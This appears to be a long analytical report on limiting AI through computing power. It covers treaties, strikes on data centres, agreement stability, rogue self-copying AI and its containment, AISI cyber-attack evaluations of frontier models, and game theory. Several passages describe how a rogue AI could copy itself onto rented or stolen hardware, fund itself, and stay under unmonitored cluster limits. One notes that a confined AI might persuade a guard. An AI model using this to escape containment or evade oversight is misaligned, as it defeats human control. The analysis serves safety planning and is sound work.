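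Governments would search for hidden chips using sales records, electricity use, informers and inspections. New chips are easier to track because very few factories make them. Inspectors would also check whether the chips in monitored buildings were training new models or running old ones. If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt its project by other means.

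One way round the limit on clusters is to link many small ones over the internet. About 1,600 clusters of 16 chips have as much computing power as the 25,000 chips in the example, if the links don't slow the work down. Peter Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the 16-chip limit, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic such a project would create.

Scher and colleagues admit that better methods could weaken the treaty. They estimate from past trends that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2. Another invention like that might come with little warning. They therefore want to ban research that would make general AI more capable, and to check compliance partly by interviewing the thousands or tens of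 thousands of people with the skills to do such research. They believe the treaty would work technically if governments adopted it now, but acknowledge that governments have no will to do so.

They also acknowledge that nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous AI, so they set the limit low. The claim that no run below 10<sup>24</sup> can produce a dangerous AI is testable, since a single dangerous AI from a smaller run would refute it. The claim that the limit has to be this low is the kind of claim Herley describes, that a measure is necessary, and a safe model above the limit wouldn't refute it.

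### How long a hundredfold cut would last

If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a constant factor each year, the time it takes for better methods to cancel a cut is

years = log(size of the cut) ÷ log(yearly factor)

If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, better methods would offset a hundredfold cut in log 100 ÷ log 3, or about 4.2 years. Someone could then train an AI as capable as today's 10<sup>26</sup>-operation models without exceeding 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The cut would still have made a large difference, because the largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year. Without the cut, 4.2 years of that growth would have made them about 850 times larger than today's, and they would have used the better methods too.

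The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives that study's result as a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The interval corresponds to a yearly factor between 1.8 and 6.3.

Recent estimates are mostly higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes improvements made after the main training. For each level of capability, it finds the models that reached that level with the least computing so far and draws a line through them. The median line gives a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gives 60. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between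 2 and 50.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Time to cancel a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 study, models from 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 4.2 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 2 years |
| Epoch AI, range | 2 to 50 | 6.6 years to 14 months |
| MIRI, expected for the next year | 20 | 18 months |
| MIRI, weighted average for 2023 to 2025 | 60 | 13 months |

The range is wide partly because companies seldom publish how much computing power they used, so some of the trend lines are fitted to only a handful of models. Developers may also tune models to do well on the standard tests, which would make progress look faster than it is.

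These figures may also overstate how quickly better methods would offset a treaty's cut in computing power. Some of the savings come from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the training computation. But somebody has to train the teacher first, so distillation would help a developer much more in catching up with an existing model than in surpassing the best one. Under MIRI's treaty, today's models would still be available as teachers, but nobody could train bigger ones.

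Some improvements also save more computing at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that a transformer needed 6.3 times less computing than an older design in a run of 10<sup>15</sup> operations, and 26 times less in a run of 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If that pattern holds at much larger scales, most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 came from using two inventions in ever larger runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which better methods help only while there is enough computing power to exploit them. If computing power stops growing at *T*, capability stops rising at *T*<sup>2</sup>, however good the methods become.

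A cap on computing might therefore slow the progress that would otherwise cancel its effect. But Epoch AI's observation that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training runs is evidence against the extreme case. Researchers working under a cap would also have more reason to look for methods that suit small runs. And if governments set the cap too high, they can't undo the discovery of a method. Peter Barnett considers the effects of better methods almost impossible to reverse, but he thinks governments could, with difficulty, deal with hidden chips.

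### Threatening to destroy a rival's chips

Governments that don't trust each other enough for a treaty might use threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a country with a large lead in AI could dominate the others, so its rivals would sabotage its projects first, by methods ranging from hacking to missile strikes on data centres. If every country expects this, none has much reason to race. The paper calls this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war.

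Researchers at RAND objected that the threat to bomb data centres is not credible. A government that bombs data centres in a nuclear-armed country risks nuclear war, and the threatened country knows this, so it may ignore the threat. The attacker would also have to act on a forecast, because it aims to strike before the superintelligence exists.

A quantitative model posted on an internet forum in 2026 estimates how much time the strikes would gain if a government carried them out. Its inputs are a forecast of chip production, data on existing clusters, and an earlier model of how computing power speeds up AI research. It assumes that China has about 9% of the world's AI computing power when the strikes begin.

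In the model, destroying 50% to 90% of a country's existing chips causes little delay, because the country soon installs new ones. For example, suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and plans to double its total every year. If a strike destroys 90 units but construction continues as planned, the country will have 110 units a year later.

| Time since the strike | Total without the strike | Total after the strike | Delay |
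|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 200 | 110 | 10 months |
| 2 years | 400 | 310 | 4 months |
| 3 years | 800 | 710 | 2 months |

Destroying the chip factories gives a maximum delay nearly ten times as long. But this works best early, before anyone has much evidence of danger, because by the time powerful AI is close, the country already has most of the chips it needs. Hitting the factories and the data centres together keeps the strikes effective for longer, and also destroying 90% of all new chips every month gives the longest delays. The model suggests that strikes would delay a country by one to five years, and by no more than three if they come in the last year before superintelligence.

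Governments could also recover much of the lost time. In one scenario, a government takes 90% of the surviving chips and gives them to its leading AI company, which almost cancels the effect of a strike on both data centres and factories. A blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could leave the leading American company with more chips than it would have had without the blockade.

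The results depend on the assumption that the country under attack rebuilds as fast as it had planned to expand. Investors might refuse to pay for rebuilding bombed sites, and the delay would then be longer unless the government paid instead. The model covers only attacks on computing, and nobody has measured how much computing a superintelligence would need. Its conclusion that a campaign would have to hit several dozen sites, and so would be hard to present as a limited action, depends less on these assumptions.

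### Why more chips shorten an agreement's life

Countries that agree to stop improving their AI may keep building data centres. MIRI's treaty would allow this if inspectors could monitor the chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how building them could undermine the agreement. If one country secretly restarts, it will progress faster with more chips, so the other has less time to notice and respond.

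In his example, the follower is six months behind the leader when both stop. If it cheats immediately, it needs 12 months to catch up, because much of its earlier progress came from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. Because computing power doubles every six months, a follower that waits a year before cheating needs only 8.6 months, and one that waits two years needs 5.7, even though its AI has not improved during the wait.

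Gan then calculates whether a country would gain by cheating. Each country gets 2.5 points if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time, and 1 if both race. Cheating that is caught in time leads to a race. If the chance of being caught is *p*, a country that cheats averages 3.2 − 2.2*p* points, which is no better than the 2.5 for keeping the agreement once *p* reaches 32%. Inspectors must therefore have at least a 32% chance of detecting cheating before the follower catches up, so a shorter catch-up time requires more intensive monitoring.

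However, monitoring lowers each country's score, and neither country will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 points it gains by avoiding a race. With the penalty that Gan chose for monitoring, enough monitoring stays within that limit only while the catch-up time is at least 6.9 months. The catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
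|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries must do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The agreement can't start |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | The agreement can't start |

Gan offers this as a test for agreements such as Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project that includes a five-year pause. He chose the points and the monitoring cost for illustration and says that some of them are not based on evidence, so the months are not a forecast. He also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is a decisive victory, although in his own example a leader that waited out the full three-year pause would still reach the final stage first.

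Under other agreements, too, the warning time shrinks as computing power grows. In Gan's equations it would stop shrinking if the follower's research capacity stopped growing, so a freeze on new chips would help an agreement last. But better research methods, which inspectors can't count, would shorten the warning time much as extra chips do.

### What a self-copying AI would need

All these measures apply before anyone has trained a dangerous AI. Once trained, the AI might copy itself to computers that it rents or steals, and earn money to pay for more. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, analysed this possibility in 2024 and called it "rogue replication". It found no decisive barrier that would keep a sufficiently capable AI from spreading widely.

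A single copy needs few resources. The best downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which an office connection of one gigabit a second can send in a little over two hours. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them can hold such a model, and MIRI's proposed treaty would leave clusters up to that size unmonitored. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per chip, the cluster costs about $420,000 a year. A thousand such clusters would cost about $420 million a year and need 16,000 chips, which would be much harder to hide.

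The first copy is therefore more likely to run short of money, or lack a way to rent computers anonymously, than to run short of chips. Cloud companies could check customers' identities, and banks could block payments. If each copy earns enough to set up another every two months, the authorities must find and shut down more than half of the copies every two months to make the population shrink. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

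### Pulses, shutdowns and hunter AIs

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what the United States could do about an AI that has spread around the world or is about to, threatens a catastrophe, and may be able to survive without human maintenance. He looks for measures that the country could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

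The most destructive option is to explode nuclear warheads in space. Each explosion causes an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden voltages in wires on the ground. At the strongest level, 50,000 volts per metre, a wire one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, enough to destroy small components. But a metal-clad building without windows would reduce the field tenfold, and large data centres may be well shielded in this way. A single explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions.

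Vermeer lists four things that would all have to be true for this to make sense:

- The pulse damages the electronics that the AI depends on.
- The United States has enough suitable warheads and ways to deliver them.
- The attack hurts the AI more than it hurts the people fighting it, who would lose much of their electricity supply.
- Other nuclear powers don't mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.

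He thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four hold. He also says nobody can find out what a pulse would do under real conditions without setting one off, although laboratories have tested shielding and surge protectors.

The purpose of shutting down the internet would be to isolate the AI's copies from each other. One way is to attack the system that translates names such as rand.org into numerical addresses. It depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States. But nearly 2,000 copies of these servers exist, and other computers store recent answers, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day. An AI could also avoid the problem by keeping a list of numerical addresses. Vermeer thinks this attack may still be easier than disabling the system that chooses routes for data, because that would require the government to control nearly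 all the largest network companies at once, and most of them are probably foreign. Closing the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points and cutting the main groups of undersea cables would stop most traffic, but there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 cables, as well as satellites and private lines.

None of this would delete any copies of the AI. People would have to hunt for them without the internet, while banks, power companies and emergency services struggled to operate.

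Vermeer's last option is to fight the rogue AI with software. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up processing time on pointless calculations, leaving less for the AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. It would have to be capable enough to beat the rogue AI while remaining under human control, and Vermeer thinks these requirements may conflict. Its advantage is that its makers could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to rely on machines it had broken into. That helps only if the side with more computing power tends to win, as it does in Hex when both players start from equal positions.

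Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, though he thinks the software has a better chance than the others. He says the priority should be to keep such an AI from appearing. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, so his study doesn't show that nothing would work. He says these measures would probably be better than a pulse when people know where the AI is. Some of his doubts rest on what a "very clever" AI might do, such as building new routes through systems it controls. That may be right, but unless he specifies how clever, an AI's failure to do this couldn't refute the assumption.

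### What audits, drills and measurements can test

Several claims about denial need no superintelligence to test. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Claim | Test | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "Inspectors can find 1,000 hidden chips within 90 days" | A government hides some by arrangement and inspectors search | They don't find them in time |
| "Monitors can tell training from ordinary use" | Engineers try to disguise a training run | A disguised run passes |
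| "No model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations will match today's best before 2030" | Developers train the best model they can at that size each year | One matches it |
| "Cloud companies can cut off a suspect customer within an hour" | An unannounced drill | It takes longer |
| "Today's AI agents can't earn enough to pay for their own computers" | Researchers give agents a budget and supervised access to real work | One makes a profit |

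Somani and colleagues recommend regular training exercises for AI companies and better tracking of computing power by governments. In four runs of the RAND exercise about a cyberattack by a rogue AI, Smith and colleagues found that participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. A shutdown plan is therefore of little use if nobody can quickly work out who is attacking. These exercises test officials and their plans, but they don't test whether the measures would stop an AI.

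Peter Barnett writes that if a country trained a dangerous model and then deleted it, the country might be unable to prove to others that no copies remained. Finding a copy would refute the claim that none remain, but no search could confirm it.

Any real AI has limits, and denying it computing power can lower them. Denial can't bound an adversary assumed to be unlimited, because that adversary would get the chips anyway. When inspectors know where a real AI's chips are, they can also quantify its computing limit, which lets people make a bounded safety claim. At the speed assumed earlier, an AI confined to 16 H100s can do about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in a week. That is far too few to find a 128-bit key by trying every possibility, but it may be enough to write a persuasive message to a guard.

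Once copies of an AI are running on machines that nobody has identified, people can only guess how much computing power it has. Even for chips that inspectors can see, the estimate needs regular correction because better methods let an AI do more with the same hardware. If methods improve threefold a year, next year's AI could do as much with 16 chips as this year's could with 48.

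## AI attackers and defenders in software security

A limit on an AI's computing power is more useful if people know what the AI can do within it. Testers can measure this in software security because AI models already attack and defend computer systems, and each model can be given the same budget, usually set in tokens (pieces of words).

### How success grows with the budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the hacking ability of advanced models in two ways. In its narrow tasks, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. In its "cyber ranges", the model starts inside a simulated company network and must complete a long chain of steps to take over the network.

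AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular raised the usual limits on their tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Success rates in its tests grew roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Older models gained less from the extra tokens. An attempt at the full limit cost about $10 on average, so tests under the old limits had missed abilities that almost any attacker could afford to use.

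If each doubling of the token budget adds five percentage points to the success rate, going from 30% to 50% takes 16 times the budget, and going from 50% to 70% multiplies the budget by 16 again. The cost per success (the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed) falls at first as the budget grows. It then rises because the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong.

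AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Models get 100 million tokens per attempt. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, the model that weakened HAWK, was the first to finish the range. The table also uses later results from AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

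| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Attempts that finished, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 3 |
| Most capable American models by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 or 7 |

The best models were still improving at 100 million tokens, so nobody knows where their gains would level off. Weaker models did level off. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, for example, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says it is unclear whether such a model lacks the skill for the next step or can't keep a long plan going.

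On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, such as by trying an attack and seeing whether it succeeds.

### A larger budget or a newer model

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, measures a model by the length, in human working time, of the tasks it completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from about 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier estimated that, with the budget fixed at 2.5 million, new models doubled the length every 4.7 months. A sevenfold gain is about 2.8 doublings, so by this rough comparison, using 20 times as many tokens increased the length about as much as 13 months of new models.

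That figure is uncertain. The models released in April 2026 beat the 4.7-month trend. The longest task in the suite takes a human 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate is partly an extrapolation. Newer models also make better use of extra tokens, so progress over the past year looked about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones with the same budget, which isolates the effect of the newer model. The later version finished six of ten attempts, up from three. With so few attempts, though, a gap that large would appear about a quarter of the time even if the two versions were equally good.

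Outside security, MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs roughly 25 times as much inference compute to match the original. As in Hex, more inference compute can partly replace training, but only up to a point, because performance stopped rising with extra tokens in every period that MIRI examined.

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced results from a much harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger protections than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted weaknesses. Experts spent five months designing, building and securing it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median cost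 of a success was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

AISI's chief executive said he had expected the range to last much longer (Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*). The result refuted that expectation, but it is weaker evidence about real companies. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse and one of Windows' own protections, nobody was watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026)). Twelve successes out of twelve are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

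The missing defenders matter because evading detection may be a separate skill from finding and using flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 100% on finding and using flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models scored 52% and 51% on evading detection. GPT-6 Astra also failed against fully hardened targets.

### Is security a spending contest?

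The day after AISI published its April results, Drew Breunig's *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) drew on them to argue that if a model keeps finding flaws for as long as someone pays for tokens, a system's owners have to spend more on finding its flaws than attackers will. Breunig, a writer, compared this with Bitcoin mining, in which computers guess numbers until one passes a test and the side that can afford more guesses wins more often. He wrote that winning depends on paying more rather than on being clever.

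As a result, widely used free software could become safer, because its users can share the cost of searching it for vulnerabilities. Willison (2026) also made this point. Breunig added that attackers have more reason to spend money on popular software too.

Breunig estimated that one attempt at The Last Ones costs $12,500. Crosley (2026), in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, points out that Breunig priced every token at the rate for tokens the model writes, which is five times the rate for tokens it reads. AISI later priced a run by Opus 4.6 at about $85. Cheaper tokens let many more people attack, but they don't refute Breunig's argument, since defenders pay less too.

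Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who created the Redis database and writes as antirez, replied that Bitcoin is the wrong comparison. A Bitcoin miner who guesses enough numbers will find one that passes, but a model that searches the same code repeatedly eventually runs out of new lines of thought. After that, what it can find is limited by its intelligence rather than the number of searches.

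His example is a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, that a model can recognise only by connecting several facts that seem harmless separately. He tried a weaker model and found that it sometimes pointed to the right place without understanding what was wrong. Somewhat stronger models make fewer things up, so they are less likely to report the flaw at all. The start-up AISLE, however, claims that even some small models recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Both could be right, because a model that flags many harmless lines will also flag some faulty ones. Counting the false alarms would show how much of a model's success was luck.

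### Two predicted curves

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a weak model searches it repeatedly. If Breunig is right, the model can find every flaw, and each search has, say, a 3% chance of finding any particular one. If Sanfilippo is right, perhaps 50 of the flaws are too hard for the model to find, and each search has a 6% chance of finding any particular one of the others.

| Number of searches | Flaws found if all are within reach | Flaws found if half are out of reach |
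|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 26 | 23 |
| 100 | 95 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 50 |

After ten searches the two curves are almost the same, so a test with a small budget can't settle the dispute. But suppose the defender runs 1,000 searches with the weak model and repairs everything it finds, and then an attacker searches once with a better model that has a 6% chance of finding any given flaw. In the first case nothing is left to find, but in the second 50 flaws remain, and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding at least one. An attacker with the same weak model as the defender would find none of them, however many searches it ran.

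Real flaws range from easy to very hard, which may be why AISI's curves keep rising slowly, while these flatten early. Over the budgets AISI tried, the best models' steady gains fit Breunig's view. GLM-5.2's stall and GPT-5.6 Sol's failures fit Sanfilippo's view, though a failure can also mean the budget was too small. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

A fairer test would spend the same amount on each model. At the advertised prices, $85 pays for one run by Opus 4.6 or 71 runs by the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each of AISI's averages comes from ten runs. If DeepSeek got no further in 71 runs than in ten, that would be strong evidence for Sanfilippo's view.

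### Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview

Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April 2026 together with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model to search their own software for flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reaches different conclusions about the model's ability to build a working attack on a known flaw and its ability to find new flaws.

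Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of tests into one score for how well AI models build attacks. On this score, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 3 and 13 months. GPT-5.5, released around the same time, was about 3 months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. The number of serious flaws published by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, so the organisations may have found more because they searched more. Mozilla found 271 flaws in one version of Firefox with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as in an earlier version with Opus 4.6 (The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*), but it may also have searched more. To separate the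 model's effect from that of the spending, somebody would have to run both models on the same code with the same budget.

The closest thing to such a test is Mythos Preview's search of curl, a widely used data-transfer program that people and earlier AI tools had already searched thoroughly. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models had already found the flaws Mythos Preview would otherwise have found. It thinks the new model is more likely to help by saving people time, through fewer false alarms overall and better judgement of which flaws matter.

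### Flaws found, exploited and fixed

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports to free software projects. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has tracked it in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* and in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
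| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

In about two months, the number of findings from the model grew by nearly 12,000, while the number of recorded fixes rose by 15. By November, software maintainers had been told about another 4,866 flaws but had not yet fixed them.

A backlog also forms earlier, when people check whether the candidate flaws are real. In October, Anthropic had checked by hand only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidates, and said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate" them (Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026)). It has since sent thousands of unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, which shifts the checking to the maintainers but doesn't reduce it. When curl's maintainer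 reviewed 34 reports from Anthropic, he found that 19 weren't security flaws and confirmed six as minor flaws.

Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger understates the repairs because it omits whatever Anthropic's partners fix in their own software. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone exceed the ledger's total. Large companies with paid engineers can evidently keep up better than volunteers.

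Attackers have used few of the flaws that AI found. VulnCheck confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 in the first half of 2026, or 1.3%, about the same share as for other flaws (Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*). Google, which keeps a separate and stricter count, found that the number of flaws published each month doubled between January and August 2026, and that attackers used only 0.23% of those published in 2026. The number they used still rose, from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, 2026).

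Attackers can move quickly when they want to exploit a flaw. In November, VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a medical records program, and set up decoy copies of it. The first attacks arrived within a day (Baines 2026, *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*). By contrast, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took about two weeks to repair on average, and users then had to install the repair.

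The main constraint therefore depends on the job. On Zero Energy, it seems to have been the quality of the model. When a model can already do the task, a larger budget makes success more likely. For volunteers defending free software, the main constraint is the time of people who can check and repair code. Spending more tokens on the search, as Breunig recommends, only adds to their backlog unless someone also pays for repairs or AI models take over more of that work.

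### Evidence that one side is gaining

If attackers were gaining more from AI than defenders, they should increasingly find flaws first. VulnCheck's figures don't show this yet. The share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 29% in 2025 to 23% in the first half of 2026. The number of such flaws hardly changed, at roughly 115 in those six months compared with an average of 128 per half-year in 2025. Google's count, however, rose from eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August alone. Garrity thinks the evidence so far favours defenders. But both companies can count only attacks that somebody noticed, and Herley's work on security claims faces the same limit.

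Defenders would be gaining if the flaws were running out. Two separate searches of the same program can give an estimate of how many are left. If one model finds 40 flaws, another finds 50, and 20 are on both lists, the second model found half of the first model's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws. That puts the total at about 100, including 30 that neither model found. The estimate is too low if the models tend to miss the same flaws, so it would help to use models from different companies. The jump in duplicates in Anthropic's ledger could be an early sign that searches are turning up the same flaws, or it could just be late bookkeeping.

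Neither measure covers attacks on a network that someone is actively defending. AISI plans to add active defenders to its ranges. If it also varied a defending AI's token budget, it could measure how many defender tokens it takes to offset one attacker token. If a defender with ten times the attacker's budget stopped no more attacks than one with an equal budget, that would be strong evidence against the claim that security is a spending contest.

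## Game theory of agents with unequal computing power

Game theorists have studied players with limited computing power since the 1980s. Because their games are far simpler than an attack on a company network, they can prove exactly how much extra computing power helps a player. In some games it doesn't help, and in a few it hurts the player who has it.

### Matching pennies and the minimax value

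In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins a point if the coins match, and the opponent wins a point if they differ. If the matcher shows heads 60% of the time, an opponent who works this out will always show tails, and the matcher will win only 40% of the rounds. A matcher who flips a fair coin instead wins half of the rounds on average, whatever the opponent does, and no other strategy guarantees as much.

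That half a point per round is the game's minimax value. In any game where one player's gain is the other's loss,

value = the highest average that one player can guarantee = the lowest average to which the other can hold that player

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, in a two-player zero-sum game, the most one player can guarantee winning on average equals the least the other can hold that player to, provided that both have a finite number of options and may choose among them at random. This amount is called the value of the game. A player who can guarantee the value will average at least that much against any opponent, even one with unlimited computing power. The drawback is that a strategy that guarantees the value may not exploit a weak opponent. In matching pennies, for example, a player who flips a coin wins only half of the rounds on average, even against an opponent who always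 shows heads.

People are bad at being random. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) cites a study in which professional tennis players switched sides too often when serving. Computers usually use pseudorandom numbers, which a program calculates from a short random number called a seed. If the seed has 40 bits, an opponent who tests a billion seeds a second can try them all in about 18 minutes and then predict every number the program produces. A 256-bit seed is as safe from this attack as a 256-bit key.

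### Players as small machines

Theorists often model a limited player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. The number of states measures how much the machine can remember.

Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* describes two automata of different sizes playing matching pennies forever. Elchanan Ben-Porath proved that the larger machine gets almost no lasting benefit from its size unless it is exponentially larger. A smaller machine with *n* states can protect itself by flipping *n* coins beforehand and repeating that sequence.

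Suppose the smaller machine has 1,000 states. From any given state, the larger machine can play in only one way, and the chance that this correctly predicts at least 600 of the next 1,000 coin flips is less than one in a billion. If the larger machine has a million states, the chance that even one of them does this well is less than one in a thousand. So a machine a thousand times larger will almost certainly win fewer than 60% of the rounds. To win nearly all of them, it would need somewhat more than 2<sup>1000</sup> states. Each extra coin flip in the sequence roughly doubles the number of states needed, much as each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the number of keys an attacker must try.

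### A hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Halpern and Pass use these points:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 each | −5 for you, 5 for the other |
| You defect | 5 for you, −5 for the other | −3 each |

In any single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. If two players with unlimited computing power know they will play exactly 100 rounds, both will defect in round 100, because nobody can punish them afterwards. Nothing they do in round 99 can then change round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning works back to the first round. Each finishes with −300 points, although each would have had 300 if both had cooperated throughout.

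Suppose both players are automata with at most 99 states, and both use the "grim" strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. This strategy needs only two states. The table gives the most a player could earn by switching strategies while the other stays with grim.

| First defection | Best possible total |
|---|---|
| Round 1 | −292 |
| Round 98 | 290 |
| Round 99 | 296 |
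| Round 100 | 302 |
| Never | 300 |

A player can gain only by defecting in round 100, which requires counting the rounds. While both machines cooperate, each receives the same signal every round, so a machine that enters the same state twice will repeat the same loop for the rest of the game and never defect. To cooperate for 99 rounds and then defect, a machine needs 100 states. If both machines have 99 or fewer states, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

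Neyman (1985), in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, proved that if the game is long enough, nearly full cooperation remains possible even when the number of states is the cube of the number of rounds. A result that held only for machines too small to count to 100 would be of little interest, since any real computer can do that. The equilibrium uses up the players' memory. Halpern and Pass explain that the players have to remember a series of random moves, which takes a great many states. Cooperation breaks down once the machines are exponentially large in the number of rounds, because they can then do everything that unlimited players can.

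### When computing has a price

Neyman limits the number of states a machine can have but sets no penalty for using states within that limit. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) instead imposes a tiny penalty for each state, in a game that never ends. His players care first about their average score and only then about using fewer states.

This makes full cooperation impossible. If two grim machines always cooperate, neither ever uses the state in which it punishes the other, so each player can save a fee by removing it. But if one machine can't punish, the other player gains by defecting. Rubinstein proves that the players either defect forever or end up in a cycle where one defects while the other cooperates, so that they use every state regularly. In his version of the game, players who take equal turns average 1 point each a round, compared with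 2 if both cooperate. Limited memory can therefore help or prevent cooperation, depending on how the limit is modeled.

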